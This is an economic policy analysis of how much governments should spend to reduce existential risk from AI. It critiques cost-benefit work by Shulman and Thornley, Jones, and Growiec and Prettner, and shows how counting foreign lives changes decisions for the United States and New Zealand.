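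A package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even though some of its parts fail. A government doesn't have to fund all of this one, so it should consider what each additional dollar achieves. Suppose the best half of the spending produced 90% of the risk reduction. On the cautious assumptions, the first $200 billion would bring $581 billion in benefits, but the other $200 billion would bring only $65 billion, and the government should drop that second half. When total benefits exceed costs by only 60%, even moderate differences between the parts will leave some of them failing.

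Shulman and Thornley reply that they chose nearly every number to make the package look worse. They rounded the cost up, used the lowest VSL and the highest discount rate, assumed that all the costs come first and the benefits last, and ignored catastrophes that kill fewer than 5 billion people. They also think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction than 0.1. With that estimate and the central values, the package is worth about $8.05 trillion, over 20 times its cost, and they think each part would then plausibly pass a cost-benefit test.

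In the example, the weaker half would be worth $805 billion and would pass easily. But most of the improvement comes from the estimate that the package lowers the risk by 0.5 points. With a reduction of only 0.1 points, the weaker half is worth $161 billion even at the central values, and it still fails. The reply therefore depends on the judgment that the package would lower the risk by five times as much as the main calculation assumes.

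The objection is weaker against the AI part. A government that dropped the least effective pandemic measures would still have reason to fund AI safety research if that research met its own, much lower threshold. The objection also applies within the $10 billion, because some research projects are much better than others.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) looks for the best amount to spend, rather than testing a list of measures.

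Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim this was the right amount. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones reasons that if that risk arrives once in the next ten or twenty years, spending 5 to 10% of income a year to avoid it could be appropriate.

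His model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period of T years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The probability that it does is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where x is the share of income spent on safety, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the part of the risk that money can remove. The last parameter, α, measures how well the spending works. Jones sets it by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if people spent a whole year's GDP on safety, and calls that fraction ξ.

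At baseline, the risk is 1% and the period is ten years. Half of the risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Only people alive today count. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For today's American economy, that would be about $4.9 trillion a year.

| What changes from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
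|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A future generation as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. The zeros came from simulations that combined a low risk with measures that hardly work.

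These numbers are the same in Jones's January 2025 draft and the March version, but he softened the wording. In January he wrote that it "is optimal" to invest at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios, and in March that such spending "can be justified". The abstract of the chapter he published later that year keeps the March wording. The results evidently didn't change much, because in a January 2026 interview with Gilson (2026) he still gave an average slightly above 8% and zero in about a third of scenarios. The softer wording is better, because a model with so many guessed inputs can show that an amount might be reasonable but not that it is the right one.

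### What if a country supplies only part of the effort?

Jones's estimates of the best spending on safety assume that everyone acts together. The representative person in his model pays the whole cost of safety and receives the whole benefit, so nobody can free-ride. But Jones told Gilson that the actual race between AI companies is a "classic prisoner's dilemma", and he suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

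His own condition for spending nothing shows how much this matters. In a simplified form, the best spending is zero when

ξ × T × W < 1

where W is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline, W is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Because 3 is well above 1, the person spends a lot. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the best spending would be zero.

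Now suppose that a country makes up only a fraction k of the group whose combined spending reduces the risk. If it spends 1% of its own GDP, the risk falls by only k times as much as it would if everyone spent 1%, but the country still pays its full 1%. It should therefore spend something only if

k × ξ × T × W > 1

Jones doesn't do this calculation, but it follows from his condition. With the baseline value of 3, k has to be more than a third. The 3 is an approximation, and Jones's exact term for effectiveness raises it to about 4.2, which lowers the threshold to about 24%. A country acting alone should therefore spend nothing unless it supplies at least a quarter to a third of the total effort.

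Solving the model again for different values of k, with other countries spending nothing, gives these results.

| Fraction of the total effort the country supplies | Best spending, share of its own GDP |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 33% | 8% |
| 25% | 1.5% |
| 15% | 0 |

Whether this is a problem for the United States depends on whose GDP Jones meant. He values lives at the American figure and reports spending as a share of American GDP. If spending a year of American GDP would eliminate half the removable risk, k is 1 and American action doesn't depend on other countries. If it would take a year of world GDP, k is about 0.25 at market exchange rates, which lowers the best American spending to 1.5% of GDP, or 0.15 at purchasing power parity, which lowers it to zero.

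Free-riding weakens the domestic case further. If the rest of the world were already spending 15.8% of GDP, a country with a quarter of world output would do best to spend nothing. But the United States can probably do more about AI than its share of world output suggests, since a dollar spent making American companies' systems safer may achieve more than a dollar spent elsewhere.

### A problem with the 15.8%

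Jones's own figures give a more basic reason to doubt his baseline result. By those figures, removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years removes two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 40% of one year's GDP, but it costs 158%, about four times as much.

The model appears to include ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of the person's lost consumption. If it included all ten years of lost consumption, the 3 in the zero-spending condition would become 0.3 (about 0.4 with the exact term), and optimal spending at baseline would be zero even without free-riding. Spending would be worthwhile if the risk were above about 2.4%, or if spending a year's GDP could remove more than about 80% of the removable risk.

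Jones's opening argument still holds. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. But these figures don't justify paying more than a year's GDP to avoid a third of that risk.

The correction also shows that Jones disagrees with Shulman and Thornley. On Jones's baseline curve, the first $10 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.0001 points, too little to pass even with the central values. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package passes only if early spending works many times better than that curve implies. It may well, because a government can fund the most promising research first and Jones chose his curve to describe spending across a whole economy. But in that case the two works don't confirm each other, although both conclude that governments should spend far more.

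### Growiec and Prettner's $17.3 trillion

The largest figure for the United States comes from Growiec and Prettner (2026). In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they calculate that Americans should be willing to give up 64% of GDP, or $17.3 trillion, every year to avoid p(doom), the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away people's control over their future.

Growiec and Prettner get this number by comparing two futures in which AI has taken over the world's important decisions. In one, the AI remains good for people forever. In the other, everyone dies exactly 100 years after the takeover. They calculate that people would have to give up 92% of world consumption in every year of the good future to make it no better than the bad one. They assume that countries share this cost in proportion to their consumption, which makes the American share $17.3 trillion, based on 2023 data.

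The figure depends on three other assumptions:

- Consumption grows by 30% a year after the takeover.
- The discount rate is 3%.
- Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare.

A 92% sacrifice is less severe than it sounds, because at 30% growth people would be back to today's consumption in under nine years. They would give up 58% if growth were 5%, and 27% if growth were 30% and the discount rate were 5%.

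Growiec and Prettner's analysis is not domestic-only, because they imagine a planner acting for all of humanity. Foreigners therefore have standing, and nearly everyone who would die in 100 years has not yet been born. They also leave out free-riding by assuming that every country pays its share, though they note elsewhere that solving the race inside the United States would fail if China and others didn't cooperate. The $17.3 trillion is the most Americans should pay to remove the danger completely and for certain. It is not evidence that any particular measure would do that, or even help.

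Their work is more useful for weighing what people would lose if a safety measure slowed AI down. The other two calculations leave this out, because Shulman and Thornley count only what the government would spend and Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead. Growiec and Prettner calculate how large an immediate risk of extinction a planner should accept in exchange for 30% annual growth, using a discount rate of 3%. The answer is 45% if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, but 0.28% if extra consumption loses its value faster, at a rate they consider more realistic. Anyone doing a domestic analysis of a long halt to AI development would have to choose between assumptions like these, and the choice could easily decide the result.

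### If the estimates are ten times too high

All three works depend on judgments about risk that nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, matched to the best available evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and say that a full defense would take more space than they have. They also concede that the estimates for AI are the most speculative, and that researchers' answers in one survey they cite changed implausibly after slight rewording of the questions.

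As with reciprocity, uncertainty alone doesn't reduce the expected benefit. But the people making these estimates mostly study catastrophes because they expect them, so their estimates may be wrong in the same direction. The table shows what would happen if the risk, or the reduction in it, were a tenth as large.

| Conclusion | Original assumption | Ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion package, 0.1 points, cautious values | Worth $646 billion, passes | Worth $65 billion, fails |
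| $400 billion package, 0.5 points, central values | Worth $8.05 trillion, passes | Worth $805 billion, passes |
| $10 billion for AI, removing 5% of the AI risk, cautious values | Worth $340 billion, passes | Worth $34 billion, passes |
| $10 billion for AI, as effective per dollar as the whole package, cautious values | Worth $20 billion, passes | Worth $2 billion, fails |
| Jones's baseline, before correcting the cost | 15.8% of GDP a year | Zero |
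| Growiec and Prettner, 10% chance of extinction at takeover and 10% fifty years later | 94% of consumption a year | 25% of consumption a year |

Growiec and Prettner's result is the most robust, but mainly because they assume that the spending eliminates the whole danger. The $400 billion package is still justified only if the analysis starts with the higher estimate and the central values.

The $10 billion for AI is still justified if the research would originally have removed at least about 1.5% of the AI risk. If AI safety money is no more effective per dollar than the rest of the package, the spending isn't justified. There is some reason to expect it to be more effective. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and that about 400 people were working on the problem in 2022. Both numbers have surely risen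 since, but a government could probably still find good unfunded projects in a field that small.

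## For which AI measures does the choice of standing change the decision?

Standing changes the decision only when a measure costs a country more than its own residents gain but less than the whole world gains. In the United States, good safety research is probably cheap enough to pass a cost-benefit test either way, while the case for a long slowdown of AI development could easily depend on whether foreigners count. In a small country such as New Zealand, most measures that would lower the global risk pass only if foreigners count.

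Let B be a measure's global benefit, s the share of that benefit that goes to the country's own residents, and C the cost, which those residents pay in full. The domestic benefit is then sB.

- If C is below sB, the measure passes both a domestic-only and a global analysis.
- If C is above B, it fails both.
- If C is between sB and B, it passes only if foreigners have standing.

The top of the middle range is 1/s times the bottom, where s is the American share. If every life has the same value, the American share is 4.2% and the top is 24 times the bottom. If the agency scales the value of lives to income at market exchange rates, the share is about 25% and the top is only four times the bottom.

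### Three measures for the United States

The table shows the break-even risk reductions over the next decade that follow from the rule, using Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions. On those assumptions, a 0.1-percentage-point fall in the risk of catastrophe is worth $646 billion to Americans. It is worth $15.4 trillion to the world if every life is valued at the American figure, or $2.6 trillion if the value of a life depends on income.

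| Measure | Cost to Americans | Passes both tests above | Fails both below, lives valued equally | Fails both below, lives scaled to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.00007 points | 0.0004 points |
| Shulman and Thornley's expensive measure | $1 trillion | 0.15 points | 0.0065 points | 0.039 points |
| Slowdown costing 1% of GDP a year for ten years | $3.1 trillion | 0.48 points | 0.02 points | 0.12 points |

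For the research, standing matters only if the money achieves very little, so counting foreigners helps the case for cheap research mainly when people have overestimated how well it works. Suppose each dollar lowers the risk by a tenth as much as a dollar spent on Shulman and Thornley's whole package, which they project to cost $319.6 billion before rounding up. The research is then worth $2 billion to Americans and fails a domestic-only analysis. If the analysis counts everyone in the world, the research passes at $48 billion when lives have equal value, but fails at $8 billion when the agency scales the value of lives by income.

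Shulman and Thornley use the expensive measure to show why cooperation matters. It would cost Americans $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 points, a benefit worth $646 billion to them. Shulman and Thornley think there is a moral case for counting foreigners, but their solution here is for a coalition of countries to split the cost. Suppose the allies who join have twice the American population and half the American VSL. The measure is then worth another $646 billion to them. If each side pays $500 billion, each comes out $146 billion ahead without counting any foreign lives.

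A coalition to fund the $1 trillion measure might be more stable than one to fund the $400 billion package. The package is worth buying for the United States alone, so its allies can wait for it to pay. Neither the United States nor its allies would buy the $1 trillion measure alone, so each side knows it gets nothing unless it contributes. But if the coalition has many small members, each is again tempted to free-ride because it can hope the others will cover its share.

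The result also depends on the cautious assumptions. At the central values, with a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the measure that costs $1 trillion is worth $1.6 trillion to Americans, so the United States should pay for it alone if nobody else will.

The choice of standing matters most for the slowdown. It would have to remove nearly half of the AI risk implied by Ord's estimate to pass a domestic-only analysis. To pass a global analysis, it would have to remove about 2% of that risk if all lives have equal value, or about 11% if the agency scales the value of lives by income. Someone who expects a slowdown to remove a tenth of the risk would therefore reject it on a domestic count, accept it on a global count with equal values, and narrowly reject it on a global count with income scaling.

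Growiec and Prettner find that a planner who counts everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to eliminate the danger from AI, even if the risk were as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects. That is ten times the cost of this slowdown, but it is what the planner would pay for complete safety. A slowdown that bound only American companies might remove very little of the risk, or even add to it if less careful developers took the lead.

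### New Zealand

New Zealand had 5,357,300 residents in June 2026, according to Waatea News' *Aotearoa Hits 5.36 Million*. That is 0.065% of the world's population, so the top of the middle range is about 1,500 times the bottom.

New Zealand's guidance also favors a domestic count. The Ministry for Regulation's *Cost-benefit analysis* (2026) says analysts typically count effects on New Zealanders, which leaves out benefits to overseas consumers and profits paid to foreign shareholders. The New Zealand Treasury (2026) lists a midpoint of about NZ$16.6 million and a low value of about NZ$10.8 million for the value of a statistical life, but doesn't require agencies to use either.

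With the low value and the same 7% discount rate, a 0.1-point fall in the risk is worth NZ$16.3 billion to New Zealanders. At an assumed 60 American cents to the New Zealand dollar, the $10 billion research program would cost NZ$16.7 billion. To pass a domestic-only analysis in New Zealand, the program would have to lower the risk by 0.10 points, about 66 times the reduction needed in the United States. A smaller program has the same problem, because a dollar spent on reducing the global risk brings New Zealanders about a sixty-sixth of the benefit it brings Americans.

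Domestic regulation can't do much about the global risk either. News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026) reports that New Zealand has no AI-specific law and that its AI strategy describes the country as a "sophisticated adopter" of tools built elsewhere. New Zealand could require tests of models sold to New Zealanders, as Australia plans to do for its own market, but it has only about a fifth as many customers and so less leverage over developers.

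New Zealand's size matters much less if other countries share the effort. A joint measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be worth about US$1,800 to each New Zealander and $2,000 to each American. If everyone paid about the same for it, the two governments would reach nearly the same answer even if each counted only its own people's losses.

New Zealand's most valuable measure may therefore be diplomacy. Suppose it spent NZ$5 million a year for ten years on a small team working for an international agreement that would lower the risk by 0.1 points. The NZ$50 million would break even for New Zealanders if it raised the chance of the agreement by 0.3 percentage points. This test is rather generous, because a domestic-only analysis leaves out any costs to American and Chinese companies.

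Researchers in New Zealand have made similar recommendations. *Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2018) counted only New Zealand lives at risk, but noted that dealing with some of these risks might take substantial diplomatic effort. *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) urged UN member states to press for action on AI and other neglected risks. The academics quoted in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) doubt that countries could agree on a global pact to restrain AI. They would focus on domestic oversight but also want New Zealand to have a stronger voice abroad.

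It is hard to know whether a small country can make a 0.3-point difference. The best recent example is Finland, which has about as many people as New Zealand. In September 2026 its president initiated a statement by about 20 countries, including Canada, Kenya and Australia. They called for safety tests before release, common criteria for assessing models, and an international institution that could set standards and carry out checks, according to Fakty's *Контроль над ШІ* (2026). The United States, China and Britain did not sign. The statement shows that a small country can bring others together, but not that it can change what happens in the countries where companies build the most capable models.

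### When most of the deaths are abroad

A population share gives the American share of deaths only if people die at the same rate everywhere. Suppose an AI system helps someone design a disease that kills 2% of Americans and 30% of everyone else, because many other countries have fewer hospitals and less vaccine. About 6.9 million Americans and 2.4 billion people abroad would die, so Americans would account for 0.3% of the deaths.

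A measure that lowered the chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points would save about 6,850 Americans in expectation, worth $69 billion at $10 million a life. If it cost $100 billion, it would fail a domestic-only analysis. But it would also save an expected 2.4 million people abroad. Even at $1 million each, those lives would add $2.4 trillion in benefits, so the measure would easily pass a global analysis.

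Americans would also lose trade and savings in such a disaster, but including those losses might not change the domestic result. If the United States lost a fifth of a year's GDP, reducing the chance of that loss by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $6 billion. This would raise the domestic benefit to $75 billion, still well short of the cost.

When a country can protect itself well, a domestic-only analysis can push it toward the wrong kind of measure. Such an analysis gives equal credit to stockpiling masks for Americans and preventing the disease if both save the same number of Americans, though only prevention saves anyone else. Nick Wilson, quoted by Carbon News, warns that New Zealand is poorly equipped for global shocks, partly because its farm machinery runs on imported fuel. The country might still be tempted to rely on its distance from others.

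### When a measure moves the risk abroad

The rule for B, s and C also assumes that a measure changes everyone's risk in the same direction. A law that kept new AI models off the American market until people in other countries had used them for six months might lower the risk to Americans but raise it for people abroad. Companies would find some dangerous faults before Americans were exposed to them. They would also have a reason to launch earlier abroad, so that the six months would start sooner.

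Suppose the law costs Americans $1 billion, lowers each American's risk of death by one in a million, and raises everyone else's by one in five million. It would prevent 343 American deaths and cause about 1,570 deaths abroad. In a domestic-only analysis, the benefit is $3.4 billion and the net gain is $2.4 billion. A global analysis that values lives equally also subtracts $15.7 billion for the foreign deaths, which leaves a net loss of $13.3 billion.

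Giving foreigners standing doesn't always prevent this. If the agency scales the value of lives to income at market exchange rates, the foreign deaths count for only about $2.1 billion, and the law passes a global analysis by roughly $0.3 billion even though it kills more than four times as many people as it saves. An agency should therefore report any increase in risk abroad separately, whatever it does with the total.

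### Counting what foreigners gain from AI

An agency that counts deaths abroad should also count what people abroad gain from AI and what foreign companies pay to comply with a rule. A global count can therefore weaken the case for a restriction, although supporters of strict rules sometimes treat it as if it could only help them.

Suppose the United States banned foreign customers from using its most capable models, and this lowered everyone's risk of death by one in a million. The ban would cost American companies $2 billion in profits, but Americans would gain $3.4 billion, so it would pass a domestic-only analysis. Foreigners would lose access to the models for medicine, teaching and business. If that loss were worth $100 billion, or about $13 for each person abroad, the global benefit of $82 billion would be less than the total cost of $102 billion. With income scaling, the ban would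 fail a global analysis once foreigners lost more than about $1.50 each.

Governments abroad are asking for both safety and access to AI. At the UN in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The Finnish-led statement asked countries to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global për të menaxhuar rreziqet*. An analysis that counted only the lives saved would leave out the access these governments also want.

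New Zealand's guidance is at least consistent, since it leaves out both foreign lives and foreign shareholders' profits. If a country counted foreign lives but not foreign companies' costs, almost any rule would appear worthwhile.

### What should the analysis report?

An agency can report its results without choosing one kind of standing. The simplest way is to publish both totals, which for Shulman and Thornley's $1 trillion measure are $646 billion for Americans and $15.4 trillion for the world (or $2.6 trillion with income scaling). An official can then see that the decision depends on standing.

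An article published by the Cato Institute argues for reporting two totals in climate policy, one domestic and one global. It says that a global figure alone treats policymakers as indifferent to whether Americans or other people benefit, while a domestic figure alone would undermine policies that encourage cooperation. It also warns that an agency that publishes no domestic estimate may discourage researchers from improving one. This could matter for AI, because analysts know little about which countries would suffer most. But both totals depend on the same guess about how much the measure lowers the risk, and a reader who concentrates on the difference between them may forget that this guess could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

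Break-even figures make that guess explicit. The $1 trillion measure has to lower the risk by 0.15 points to pass a domestic-only analysis and by 0.0065 points to pass a global one that values all lives equally. When analysts can put a dollar value on only the costs or only the benefits, the Ministry for Regulation recommends calculating a break-even figure and then making an informed judgment about whether the required benefit is plausible. But a tiny threshold can look easy to meet even when nobody has evidence that the measure meets it. A single break-even figure also would not work for the law that exposed foreigners to new models first, because it is calculated as if everyone's risk falls together.

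A partial weight shows how much an official would have to care about foreigners. The weight at which a measure breaks even is

f = (C − sB) / ((1 − s)B)

For the $1 trillion measure, the break-even weight f is 2.4% if a foreign life is valued the same as an American one, and 18% if the agency scales the value of foreign lives to income. For a $3.1 trillion slowdown that lowered the risk by the same 0.1 points, f would be 17% with equal values. Officials who disagree about the right weight might still agree that it is above 2.4%, and so approve the first measure without settling on an exact weight. Publishing the break-even weight is better than publishing a single weighted total, which would hide both who benefits and the weight the agency chose. Neither figure distinguishes failing to help foreigners from harming them.

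A joint analysis with other governments shows what each country would gain and how much it could afford to pay. Each government can use its own VSL, so they don't have to agree on the value of a foreigner's life. But people in countries outside the group still don't count, and each member has a reason to understate its gains so that the others pay more.

The United States is unlikely to join such an analysis soon. Trump told the UN in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Other governments could start without the United States, and shared criteria for assessing models would help them agree on the size of the risk. An American agency can publish both totals and both break-even figures on its own, since all four come from one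 estimate of the risk.
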